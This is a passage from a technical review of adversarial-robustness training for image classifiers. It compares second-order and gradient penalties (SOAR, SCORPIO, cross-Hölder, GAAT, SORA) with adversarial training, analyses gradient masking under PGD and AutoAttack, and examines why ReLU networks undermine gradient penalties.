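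In the two-pixel model, the bound can then fall far below the true rise in loss. With a budget of 0.4, an attack changes the prediction and raises the loss by 1.00, and the eigenvalue bound on that rise is 1.49. Multiplying the logits by ten increases the true rise to 10.0 but lowers the bound to 0.16, which is too small by a factor of more than 60. The derivation is valid for the quadratic, but the quadratic no longer approximates the loss at the edge of the budget.

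The team addressed this by taking one attack step first and computing the derivatives at the point it reaches. If a model is confidently right at the clean input but wrong at the attacked one, its loss is steep at the attacked input. In the scaled two-pixel model, the gradient has length 0.0016 at the clean input and 36 at the attacked input, so higher confidence no longer removes the penalty.

But SOAR then needs an attack at every update, even though it was an alternative to adversarial training because it didn't need one. Its derivatives also describe the loss around an attacked image. The bound has to change too, because two points in the box can differ by 2ε in every pixel value, so an expansion around an attacked point may have to cover twice the distance. By the count used for the other methods, an update takes ten passes, the same as PGD training with four steps. Two are for the attack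 step, four for the two gradients in the penalty, and four for differentiating those gradients with respect to the weights.

The penalty can still fail with the new starting point. If the model is very confident at both the clean input and the single attacked point, the derivatives are tiny at both, so the penalty is small even if there is an adversarial example elsewhere in the box.

### PGD and AutoAttack disagree

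The main experiments used a ResNet-10, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Ma's team also trained a first-order version, FOAR, which drops the Hessian from the expansion. The second attack in the table is APGD on the logit-difference loss, targeting one wrong class at a time.

| Training | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, targeted logit-difference attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
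| Adversarial training | 42.86% | 38.99% | 3.87 |
| FOAR | 32.28% | 27.56% | 4.72 |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 18.25% | 37.81 |

Under PGD, the Hessian term raises accuracy by almost 24 points over the first-order version, FOAR, and puts SOAR well ahead of adversarial training. Under the stronger attack, SOAR is the least robust of the three, even though its expansion is more accurate than FOAR's. SOAR's accuracy is less than half that of adversarial training and 9 points below FOAR's. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget, it was only 0.97%.

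Some drop in accuracy is normal. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the most effective version of ordinary PGD left the ℓ∞ defences with an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the untargeted logit-difference loss, a difference of 4.4 points. Adversarial training and FOAR lose about that much in the table, but SOAR loses nearly nine times as much. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large drop under a stronger attack as a sign of gradient masking, since a robust model's accuracy should not depend much on the attack.

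### Why cross-entropy attacks missed the adversarial examples

SOAR may collapse because it overfits to cross-entropy. Its penalty consists of derivatives of that loss, its starting point comes from an attack on that loss, and PGD-20 maximises the same loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, warns against testing only with the attack used in training, because a defence can learn to defeat that specific attack. But adversarial training also generates its examples with cross-entropy, and FOAR penalises the gradient of cross-entropy, yet neither collapses. Using the same loss for training and testing is therefore not enough to cause the failure, though it may be necessary.

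Another explanation is numerical error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1 once its logit leads the next one by about 17. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu et al., 2025) attributes part of PGD's overestimation of robustness to underflow and rounding of this kind. Before computing the cross-entropy, the paper's attack divides the logits by the gap between the two largest and multiplies them by a constant chosen to keep the gradient's relative error small.

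Croce and Hein had demonstrated the effect on an earlier defence. Almost every entry of that network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work much better. The same test would show whether rounding explains SOAR's result. Rounding is a plausible explanation because the network became very confident when the derivatives were taken at the clean input, but taking them at an attacked point was meant to prevent this.

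Cross-entropy can also mislead an attack without any rounding. For a correctly classified input with correct class c, its gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

$$g=\sum_{k\ne c}\pi_k\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_c).$$

Each class's weight is the probability the model currently gives it. When the model is confident, the wrong class with the highest logit gets almost all the weight, even if another class has a closer boundary.

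The three-class model from the section on Jacobian penalties is such a case, because class 3 has a lower logit than class 2 but a closer boundary (0.2 away instead of 0.277). An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.22 can reach class 3 by brightening pixel 2. With the original logits, PGD from the clean input finds this attack, because class 3 has enough weight to pull the search towards it. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, PGD moves towards class 2 instead. It reaches the budget limit at δ = (−0.183, 0.122), where the point is still in class 1, and stays there however many steps it takes. An attack aimed at class 3 succeeds immediately on the same scaled logits.

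SOAR's penalty would fail here as well. A single full-budget attack step also ends at (−0.183, 0.122), where class 1 leads by about 21 in the scaled logits. The gradient and the Hessian are both close to zero there, so the penalty is at its minimum even though an adversarial example is nearby. This example shows how the training and the test could both miss the same adversarial examples, but the behaviour of a ResNet-10 may also have other causes.

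It does fit the choice of attack that exposed SOAR. With correct class c and target class t, AutoAttack's targeted loss is

$$-\,\frac{z_c-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})},$$

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Like the untargeted version, this loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and the attack tries nine target classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, including those to which the model gives almost no probability.

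Gradient masking is therefore a fair description of the result, but the gradients of SOAR's logits are evidently still informative, since the targeted attack also uses gradients and finds adversarial examples for most images. PGD fails because of the way cross-entropy combines these gradients, or because of the rounding that follows. Adding more PGD steps or enlarging the budget can easily fail to reveal this problem, because neither changes the loss.

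### Why transfer attacks and SimBA did not reveal the weakness

Ma's team also ran attacks that don't use the defended network's gradients. As in the SPSA test of CURE, the gradients are probably misleading if such an attack does better than PGD. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the gradients are reliable, since a gradient-free attack may do badly because the model is robust or because the attack is poor.

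SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, needs only the model's output probabilities. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Pick a colour value of a random pixel that it has not tried before.
2. Add a fixed amount to it, and keep the change if the probability of the correct class falls.
3. Otherwise subtract the same amount, and again keep the change only if the probability falls.
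4. Repeat until the prediction changes or the attack runs out of queries.

Like cross-entropy, SimBA's search depends on the probability of the correct class. If that probability is rounded to 1, slightly raising or lowering one colour value makes no measurable difference, so SimBA rejects both changes. Even without rounding, SimBA accepts any change that immediately lowers the probability, which for a confident model mostly means moving towards the wrong class with the highest logit. It can therefore move towards the same unsuitable class as PGD.

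SimBA is also slow to use up an ℓ∞ budget. It changes one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values at a time and never changes the same one twice. Guo and colleagues designed it to keep the Euclidean length of the change small, and report that it needs 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. At that rate, going through all the values would take more than 4,000 queries. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, point out that such an attack can't undo a bad step, because every later step is at right angles to it.

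Their own Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, avoids these problems. It measures each change by the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. Each proposed change recolours a square of pixels, moving nearly all its values to one end of their allowed range, and later squares can overwrite earlier ones. Square Attack would have been the more informative gradient-free test.

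A transfer attack takes its adversarial examples from another model. It doesn't depend on the defended model's gradients or confidence, so it can get around both kinds of masking described above, but it finds only weaknesses that the two models share. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that examples made on an undefended model can fail against a defended one simply because the defended model has different weaknesses. Training with SOAR changes the loss surface a lot, so an ordinary network's adversarial examples would be little help in finding SOAR's.

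*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a substitute model as similar to the defended one as possible. For SOAR, that would be a second network trained with the same penalty from a different random start, attacked with the logit-difference loss. Djilani (2024), in *RobustBlack*, later ran 13 gradient-free and transfer attacks against robust models and found that the success of the transfer attacks depended strongly on how closely the substitute's robustness matched the target's, which supports this advice. Even the most advanced attacks had little success against simple adversarially trained networks, so a network that withstands SimBA and a few transfer attacks may be no more robust than those.

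### The same failure in other defences

SOAR's problem also occurs in defences that don't use second-order penalties. GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near a class boundary, also looked robust against ordinary PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) got past the defence by multiplying the logits by ten before computing the cross-entropy. Croce and Hein had to shrink the logits instead, so no single correction suits every model, and a loss that doesn't depend on the logits' scale removes the need to guess one.

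*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for another defence, ConjMask, which trains networks on images with the parts hidden where the pixel value and the loss gradient interact most strongly. Without adversarial training, these networks resist standard gradient attacks well, but their accuracy is close to zero under the logit-difference attack. The paper adds LogitReg, which regularises the logits directly, to protect against such attacks.

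## Solving the quadratic problem and penalising the Hessian's norm

SOAR replaces the worst case of the quadratic model with an upper bound. SCORPIO searches for the worst case itself, Cross-Hölder regularisation penalises the size of the Hessian, and GAAT runs the steps of PGD on a Taylor expansion instead of on the network. Each step on the quadratic needs a product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes at least as much computation as a PGD step on the true loss. Searching the quadratic may therefore not save computation, even though it looks easier than searching a deep network.

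### SCORPIO's search for the worst case

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, look for the change v within the budget that maximises

$$Q(v)=g\cdot v+\tfrac12\,v^\top Hv,$$

and then train on

$$\ell(x)+r\,\big[\ell(x+v)-\ell(x)\big],$$

where r sets the strength of the penalty. The quadratic serves only to choose v. The loss at x + v is the network's real loss, so training needs no double backpropagation.

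The closed-form solution doesn't cover ℓ∞ budgets, so SCORPIO uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly maximises a linear approximation and moves towards the result. It starts from v₀, the gradient scaled up to the edge of the budget. Iteration k, counting from 0, works as follows:

1. Compute the loss gradient at x + hvₖ, where h is the step of a finite difference like CURE's.
2. Combine it with the clean gradient g, which the algorithm computes once and reuses, to estimate the slope of Q at vₖ:

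$$q_k=g+\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hv_k)-g}{h}.$$

3. Find the point sₖ of the budget that lies furthest in the direction qₖ. For an ℓ∞ budget, sₖ = ε sign(qₖ).
4. Move to (1 − γ)vₖ + γsₖ, with γ = 2/(2 + k).

In the first iteration γ is 1, so the search moves directly to s₀. For the two-pixel model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and h = 1, v₀ is (−0.1, 0.067), the gradient there is (−1.09, 0.72), and s₀ is (−0.1, 0.1). This is the worst corner, which a single FGSM step would also have found.

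N iterations take N + 1 gradients, one more than PGD-N. A more accurate version, which takes gradients on both sides of x, needs 2N + 1. Each gradient takes two passes and the weight update takes another two, so the simpler version takes 6 passes with one iteration and 10 with three, the same as PGD-2 and PGD-4 respectively. Computing the clean loss separately adds at most two more passes.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts chose settings that make little use of the quadratic model. At h = 1, the formula for qₖ reduces to the true gradient at x + vₖ, and at r = 1, the training loss reduces to ℓ(x + v). When both equal 1, SCORPIO is ordinary adversarial training with a Frank–Wolfe attack. On CIFAR-10, the simpler version used values close to 1, with r = 1.05 and h between 0.95 and 1.15.

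Their theorem says that the loss at the quadratic's best point differs from the true worst-case loss by at most

$$2\varepsilon\|g\|_q+2\varepsilon^2\|H\|_{p,q}+\tfrac13\varepsilon^3M,$$

where ‖H‖ is an operator norm and M limits the third derivatives within the budget. The first two terms are unnecessary. The true worst point can't score higher on the quadratic than the quadratic's own maximum, so only the approximation error at the two points can separate their losses, and the last term covers that. But even this tighter bound requires the exact maximum of Q and a loss with three continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have.

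### Comparison with gradient and curvature penalties

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack on the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained separate networks for the two budgets.

| Training | Clean, ℓ∞ network | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean, ℓ2 network | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 82.5% | 7.1% | 89.2% | 32.2% |
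| CURE | 81.1% | 22.4% | 88.3% | 53.7% |
| SCORPIO, three iterations | 82.7% | 48.7% | 88.7% | 66.8% |
| PGD-10 | 81.7% | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.8% |

SCORPIO more than doubles CURE's robust accuracy at 8/255 and comes within 1.2 points of PGD-10. On SVHN at the same budget, robust accuracy was 30.9% for CURE, 52.2% for SCORPIO and 52.5% for PGD-10. The CURE baseline looks weak, though. Moosavi-Dezfooli's own ResNet-18 has almost the same clean accuracy and keeps 33.70% under AutoAttack, a much stronger test. One would also expect a method that trains on attacked images to beat the penalties, so SCORPIO's lead is weak evidence for the value of second derivatives.

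For the ℓ2 budget, a single iteration of SCORPIO beat PGD-3 on both robust accuracy under a 100-step attack (65.97% to 62.81%) and clean accuracy (89.42% to 87.62%). If SCORPIO computes the clean loss separately, both methods take 8 passes per update, so this would be a real advantage. However, the PGD-3 baseline may have been badly tuned, because it is less accurate on clean images than the PGD-10 network, and training with fewer attack steps normally raises clean accuracy.

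### Did SCORPIO avoid gradient masking?

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts base their claim that SCORPIO avoids masking on two tests. In the first, they raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, which lowered the one-iteration network's accuracy by only 0.4 points. In the second, they ran the gradient-free attack SimBA on 1,000 images and compared the margins it reached with those from PGD-100. SimBA did clearly better than PGD-100 on 12 images for SCORPIO and on 29 for adversarial training. They conclude that SCORPIO causes less masking than adversarial training.

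SOAR passed tests of both kinds, then lost most of its robustness under a better attack. The SimBA comparison is especially hard to interpret because SimBA and PGD had different perturbation budgets. As configured, the basic form of SimBA could change up to 200 colour values by 0.2 each, while PGD could change every value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. A larger margin under one attack could therefore come from either its search method or its budget.

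The attack on the margin is better evidence, because it makes the kind of change that exposed SOAR's failure. Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin lowered SCORPIO's accuracy only from 50.5% to 48.7%, and that of adversarial training from 51.5% to 49.9%. SCORPIO is therefore unlikely to fail as SOAR did. But the attack took only ten steps, and the targeted versions tried one random class per image instead of all nine. AutoAttack would probably lower the 48.7% by a few points, as it usually does for adversarially trained networks.

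### Cross-Hölder regularisation

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalise the curvature of the logits instead of the loss. For a correct class c and a wrong class j, let f = z_c − z_j be the gap between their logits. An attack that makes the model prefer class j has to bring f down to zero, and their theorem gives a minimum size for it:

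$$\|\delta\|_p\ \ge\ \min\left(\frac{f(x)}{G+\tfrac12K_RR},\ R\right)\quad\text{for every } R>0.$$

G is the ℓq norm of f's gradient at x, and K_R is the largest (p, q) operator norm of f's Hessian within distance R of x.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the attacker moves a distance a, no more than R. The slope lowers f by at most Ga, and the curvature lowers it by at most ½K_R a², which is no more than ½K_R Ra. For the attack to succeed, the total decrease must reach f(x), so a is at least the fraction in the bound. If the attacker moves further than R, the distance is already greater than R, so the smaller of R and the fraction is a lower bound in both cases. The bound is largest when R equals the fraction. With a gap of 1, a slope of 1 and K_R = 2 at every radius, it is 0.62, compared with 1 if there were no curvature. For constant curvature, the result is CURE's lower bound with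 the logit gap in place of the loss. Unlike CURE's, it holds for the real network, because K_R covers the whole neighbourhood. With several wrong classes, the smallest of their bounds applies.

Computing K_R would need another search, so the training penalty uses only the Hessian at x and loses the guarantee:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda_1\sum_{j\ne c}\Big(\|\nabla f_j(x)\|_q+\lambda_2\|H_j(x)\|_{p\to q}\Big).$$

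Without the second term, this is a form of cross-Lipschitz regularisation. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a random direction v for every image and every wrong class.
2. Take ten gradient steps that increase ‖Hⱼv‖, rescaling v to length 1 after each.
3. Hold v fixed and differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights. If v is the true maximiser, a result called Danskin's theorem shows that this gives the right gradient.

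The method uses exact Hessian-vector products. In a ReLU network these products would be zero at almost every input, so Mustafa's team replaced ReLU with the smooth Swish function and max-pooling with strided convolutions. An exact product measures curvature only at x, unlike CURE's finite difference, which takes a long step.

With ten classes, each image has nine wrong classes, and ten steps for each make 90 steps per image. For ℓ2 norms, every step takes two Hessian-vector products, one to compute Hv and one to differentiate its length. This makes 180 products per image, while PGD-10 needs ten gradients. The paper gives no training times.

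The fixed step size may also weaken the search as training succeeds. If one eigenvalue μ dominates, each step adds about 0.1μ to the component of v along its eigenvector before rescaling. On MNIST, a random direction starts with a component of around 0.04. When μ is 5, a step or two is enough to find the eigenvector. When μ is 0.1, ten steps barely turn v towards it, so the penalty greatly underestimates the norm.

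Mustafa's team justifies the search by testing CURE's shortcut of measuring curvature along the gradient. On an undefended MNIST network, the norm found by the search most often exceeded the value along the gradient by about 5, and sometimes by far more. But the team measured the Hessian of a logit gap, while CURE penalises the Hessian of the loss. The loss's Hessian has an extra Gauss-Newton term, which for two classes lies exactly along the gradient, so the shortcut should work better for CURE than this test suggests.

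### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The team chose each method's settings by robust accuracy at budgets of 3 and 4, requiring clean accuracy of at least 99% on MNIST and 88% on Fashion-MNIST. They attacked with PGD on two losses, cross-entropy and a logit-based one, using 50 steps and ten restarts for each, and kept the lower accuracy.

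On MNIST, cross-Hölder, cross-Lipschitz and adversarial training were all quite effective up to a budget of 4. Above that, cross-Hölder did best. Its advantage over adversarial training came from the logit-based attack, since adversarial training was stronger against the cross-entropy attack. On Fashion-MNIST, cross-Hölder beat cross-Lipschitz but was behind adversarial training up to a budget of 4.

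Mustafa and colleagues plot budgets from 0 to 8 without giving their norm or pixel scale, so one can't compare the curves with other MNIST results. They call the evaluation preliminary. It suggests that penalising the Hessian has some benefit beyond a first-order penalty on simple images, but it doesn't suggest that the method could replace adversarial training on harder images.

### GAAT's inner loop

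Gong calls his method adversarial training with gradient approximation, or GAAT. It computes the derivatives once, at the clean input, and uses them in every step of the attack:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g+H\delta)\big),\qquad H\approx gg^\top.$$

The model then trains on its actual loss at x + δ. The Taylor expansion replaces only the gradients inside the attack, so a ten-step attack needs one input gradient instead of ten.

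| CIFAR-10 network | PGD-10 training | GAAT training | Robust, PGD-10 | Robust, GAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 421 min | 226 min | 46.64% | 45.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 189 min | 132 min | 42.10% | 41.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 563 min | 277 min | 46.26% | 44.54% |
| WideResNet | 1,345 min | 537 min | 47.07% | 46.27% |

GAAT cuts training time by 30% to 60% and raises clean accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but it lowers robust accuracy under PGD by 0.7 to 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy drops by about 2 points. Gong didn't test the networks with AutoAttack.

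The second-order term almost never affects the attack, however. With H = ggᵀ,

$$g+H\delta=(1+g\cdot\delta)\,g,$$

which has the same signs as g unless g·δ is below −1. That would require a random starting point that lowers the predicted loss by more than 1, which is very unlikely because random changes mostly cancel. Every step therefore moves each colour value in the same direction. Ten steps of 1/255 amount to one step of 10/255, clipped to the budget. GAAT is in effect single-step training with a random start, except that it takes the gradient at the clean input.

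The loop could be removed without changing the result. Each update would then take 4 passes, twice as many as ordinary training. Ordinary training took Gong 17 minutes for the ResNet-18 and 94 for the WideResNet, so GAAT should take roughly 34 and 188 minutes rather than 132 and 537. Its inner steps need only arithmetic on image-sized vectors, yet their measured time rose from 5 milliseconds for the ResNet-18 to 31 for the WideResNet, so the implementation probably did unnecessary work.

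### Do steps on a quadratic save anything?

| Search | Input gradients or Hessian-vector products per image |
|---|---|
| PGD, N steps | N |
| SCORPIO, N iterations | N + 1 |
| SCORPIO with two-sided differences, N iterations | 2N + 1 |
| Cross-Hölder, ten steps, ten classes | 180 |
| GAAT, any number of steps | 1 |

For the same number of steps, only GAAT saves computation, because the Hessian it uses has no effect on the search. With real Hessian-vector products, a quadratic step takes as much computation as a PGD step and gives less accurate information about the loss.

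SCORPIO could still be the better choice if it needed fewer steps. It nearly matched PGD-10 with four gradients, but PGD itself doesn't need ten. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, dropped the quadratic model and ran Frank–Wolfe on the true loss. Their PGD baselines on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned from an ordinary network for 30 epochs, show how much computation can be saved just by taking fewer steps.

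| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 44.12% | 16.49% | 15 |
| PGD-5 | 45.46% | 22.27% | 28 |
| PGD-10 | 45.38% | 22.62% | 50 |

Five steps are as good as ten at 8/255, and two are only 1.3 points worse. At 16/255, two steps are not enough. The new method uses curvature to choose the number of steps. At the start of each epoch, it counts the gradient signs that change between the first and second attack steps. If few change, it halves the number of steps, and otherwise it adds two. The method reached 45.09% at 8/255 in 17 minutes.

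Solving the quadratic more accurately takes more computation. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, approximate H⁻¹g with a combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on. The number of terms is about a twentieth of the number of values in the image, so each attack step on CIFAR-10 needs about 150 Hessian-vector products. H⁻¹g may also be a poor attack direction. If the quadratic has equal slopes along two axes but curvatures of 4 and 1, H⁻¹g moves four times as far along the flatter axis, while the best ℓ2 attack moves further along the more curved one.

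The most promising recent use of a quadratic model has no inner loop. *SORA* uses the model to set the length of a single attack step. If p is the sign of the gradient g at the start of the step and g′ is the gradient at its end, the step length is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},$$

with a maximum of twice the budget. The ratio ρ compares the slope at the two ends. When the slope falls quickly along the step, the quadratic peaks early and the next step should be shorter. The weight update already runs a backward pass at the attacked image, and extending it to the input gives g′ at almost no cost. SORA averages ρ over past batches and applies the result to the next one, with a random fraction of the step for each colour value.

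On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the step stayed at its maximum after a few early batches, so the quadratic model made hardly any difference. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset where single-step training collapses easily. SORA reached 35.54% there under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. In a separate test, removing the step-length rule cut SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's gain in robust accuracy was smaller, at 18.56% against 15.52% for N-FGSM, but its clean accuracy was nearly 8 points higher.

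## Gradient penalties on ImageNet with smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made gradient regularisation competitive on ImageNet with one of the simplest penalties, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient at the clean image. It requires no attack step or Hessian. At 4/255, their network kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.5 points less than with adversarial training. The same kind of penalty severely degraded a network with ReLU units.

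### The objective and the training recipe

The objective is

$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|g\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac{4}{255},\quad \sigma=0.225.$$

ImageNet classifiers usually divide colour values by their standard deviation σ before the first layer, so a change of ε in the image becomes a change of ε/σ in the network's input. With ε = 4/255, the term (ε/σ)‖g‖₁ is therefore the first-order worst-case rise in loss. The objective gives this term 1.5 times the weight of the clean loss, which makes the objective proportional to the first-order worst-case loss at ε = 6/255.

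The main network was a Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows of the image. Its activation function, GELU, multiplies its input a by the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, which gives a curve like ReLU with a rounded corner. Training started from a publicly available network that had already been trained in the ordinary way, which cut the schedule from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one on eight V100 GPUs.

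The adversarially trained baseline used PGD-3 and started from the same weights. Its 56.12% accuracy under AutoAttack is almost identical to the 56.16% of a published adversarially trained Swin-B, so the baseline is strong.

The size of the gradient changes drastically in the first epochs of training with the penalty, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that accuracy crashed, even with smooth activations, if they used a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate. They used AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately, halved the peak learning rate of the adversarial training recipe, and raised the penalty to full strength over five epochs. They suggest that earlier attempts may have failed partly because they didn't take such precautions.

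The recipe also softens the labels, which may matter more than it seems. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. In the two-pixel model with a label of 0.95 for class 1, multiplying the logits by ten raises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient from 1.09 to 2.50, whereas with a hard label of 1 the norm falls from 1.34 to 0.002. If the penalty uses the softened labels, as the recipe implies, a network can't avoid the penalty just by becoming more confident. The gradient still vanishes when the probabilities match the soft label exactly, but mixup keeps changing that label.

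### Results at different budgets

| Swin-B training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap between the two methods is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. It nearly triples with the first doubling of the budget and nearly quadruples with the second. This is roughly as expected if a second-order term is missing, since that term would quadruple with each doubling, although accuracy is not proportional to loss. The gaps at the two smaller budgets might be wider if the adversarial training had used those budgets. Under PGD with 100 steps, the gap kept growing beyond 4/255 but stayed below ten points at every budget up to 32/255, as both networks' accuracy fell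 towards zero.

A stronger penalty narrows the gap but lowers clean accuracy. With weights of 0.6 and 1.4, which correspond to a first-order budget of 9.3/255, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose to 52.48% and clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the two networks have nearly the same gradient size and curvature at the clean images, where the penalty acts. The average gradient has a Euclidean length of 0.31 in both, and the spectral norm of the Hessian averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for the ordinary network. Between the clean image and an attacked one, however, curvature rises much faster in the penalised network, followed by the gradient and loss. On ELLE's three-point linearity test, which samples the whole perturbation budget, the penalised network's average error is more than twice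 that of the adversarially trained network (1.86 × 10⁻⁵ against 0.82 × 10⁻⁵).

Moving the penalty away from the clean image helped slightly. Fine-tuning for ten epochs with Gaussian noise added to the images raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Starting from the adversarially trained network, one epoch with the penalty applied at PGD-3 images gave 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training alone.

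On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small residual network reached 39.60% under AutoAttack with the gradient penalty and 42.05% with PGD-3. The penalised network had much higher clean accuracy, 77.74% against 69.81%. However, the PGD-3 baseline is poor. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts got 44.12% from two-step PGD, and the single-step model on RobustBench has 43.21%, so at this budget the penalty gives lower robust accuracy than even good single-step training.

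### Checks for gradient masking

There is good evidence here against gradient masking, which is an obvious concern for a method that flattens the loss at clean images. The penalised Swin-B had about 54% accuracy under PGD-100, and AutoAttack lowered this by only another 2.4 points, whereas SOAR lost 38 points under a targeted attack on logit differences. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks lowered it by 0.08. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained Swin-B, so attacks using its own gradients were more effective, as expected when gradients are informative.

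### The activation experiment

To find out why the penalty worked so much better than before, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function of a ResNet-50. They replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained network with GELU or SiLU (another name for Swish). This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned the network for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU version. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with each method, this time weighting the clean loss and the penalty equally.

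| Activation | Clean, penalty | AutoAttack, penalty | Clean, PGD-3 | AutoAttack, PGD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU adds 1 point of robust accuracy with adversarial training and 23 points with the gradient penalty. The proposed explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on it.

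That is correct, but points where the derivative doesn't exist are so rare that a training image almost never lands on one. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) makes the related point that training can't avoid crossing the boundaries in weight space where units switch, even though those boundaries have measure zero. The larger problem is that the computed derivative is incomplete everywhere else.

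### What double backpropagation leaves out

To reduce the penalty, training needs the derivative of the input gradient with respect to a weight θ. It splits in the same way as the input Hessian:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top\big)\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}+\sum_k(\pi_k-y_k)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\nabla_x z_k.$$

In the last term, ∇ₓzₖ is built from products of weights and activation slopes. Changing θ can alter both a weight in the product and the slopes of later units. The effect on the slopes is proportional to the activation's second derivative. For ReLU, software sets that derivative to zero, so the update doesn't account for units switching on or off.

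For example, suppose a network with one pixel and one unit outputs w·max(0, x − t), with w positive and the inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope is 0 below t and w above it, so its average is w(1 − t), which falls at a rate of w as t rises. But at any single input away from the kink, a tiny change in t doesn't change the slope. Automatic differentiation therefore returns a derivative of zero with respect to t for every input, so the average is also zero and doesn't reflect the fact that raising t lowers the penalty. With a smooth activation, the inputs near t each contribute a small amount to the derivative, and the average is close to the correct value.

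Averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps in the penalty's value, as Etmann argues, but the computed derivative still omits them.

Rowan (2025), in *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, found the same error in a different field, where a network solves a differential equation by minimising an energy that contains the square of the network's slope. A ReLU network with 50 units converged to a jagged, incorrect solution, although it could represent the correct one. Even when training started at the correct solution, the updates moved the network back to the incorrect one. Squaring the ReLU removed the problem, and computing the weight gradient from finite differences of the energy largely removed it too.

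Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) ran the most direct test of the second-derivative explanation in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights, which also requires differentiating a gradient. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU both gave 76.8% accuracy. As the penalty grew, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU.

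They then changed only the second derivative that the software uses. A ReLU network with an artificial second derivative, a narrow bump around zero, nearly matched GELU. A GELU network with its second derivative set to zero did as badly as ReLU. The functions and their first derivatives were unchanged, so the smoothness of the network itself can't explain the difference.

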